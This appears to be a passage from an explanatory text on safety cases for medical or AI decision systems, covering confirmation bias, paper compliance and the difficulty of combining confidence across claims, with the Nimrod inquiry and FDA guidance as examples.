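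Critics argue that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team asked to show that its system is safe may report that retraining cut hazardous choices by 12% and leave out the 18,929 that remain. A British inquiry found this kind of failure in the safety case for a Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

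The usual reply is to make someone responsible for attacking the case. The FDA's confidence case does part of this, because the manufacturer has to defend the completeness of its list of hazards. However, the same manufacturer usually writes both arguments. A stronger safeguard is an independent reviewer with access to the data, who can run checks the developer left out. In the worked case, a simple count of past doses exposed a problem that the developer's bound had hidden.

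A related criticism concerns *paper compliance*, in which an organisation produces the right documents without making its product safer. A developer could fill in every AMLAS template for a policy that harms patients. The NHS focus groups' complaint about weak checks suggests this is a practical concern, although it doesn't show how often paper compliance happens.

Supporters reply that a safety case can change the design only if it is written during development. The FDA recommends developing the case alongside the device and updating it throughout the device's life. Its reviewers also compare the case's arguments with reports from devices already on sale, which can reveal a false claim even if it is well written. This reply is convincing only if regulators or hospitals make such comparisons. Abandoning safety cases would not solve the problem either, because a regulator would receive the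 same test reports with less explanation of how they fit together.

The third criticism is that safety experts have no agreed way to combine confidence across different kinds of evidence. Suppose a top claim needs five smaller claims to be true, and a safety board is 90% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they tend to be true or false together, it could be as high as 90%. If no two are ever false at the same time, it is only 50%. The board usually doesn't know how the claims are related, so it can't calculate this chance.

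In the worked case, the bound and the model-checking result rely on the same records, so their agreement adds less confidence than it seems to. The 95% attached to a bound describes the statistical method, while "90% confident that the list of hazards is complete" is a personal judgement, so multiplying the two would give a precise figure with no clear meaning.

Some defenders of safety cases accept this and advise against calculating a single figure. The FDA guidance allows deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative arguments and gives no formula for combining them. A safety board can instead ask which assumptions would undermine the top claim if they were false, and what evidence supports each one. Two boards could still reach different decisions from the same case, but they could identify the assumption they disagree on and decide what further evidence to collect.
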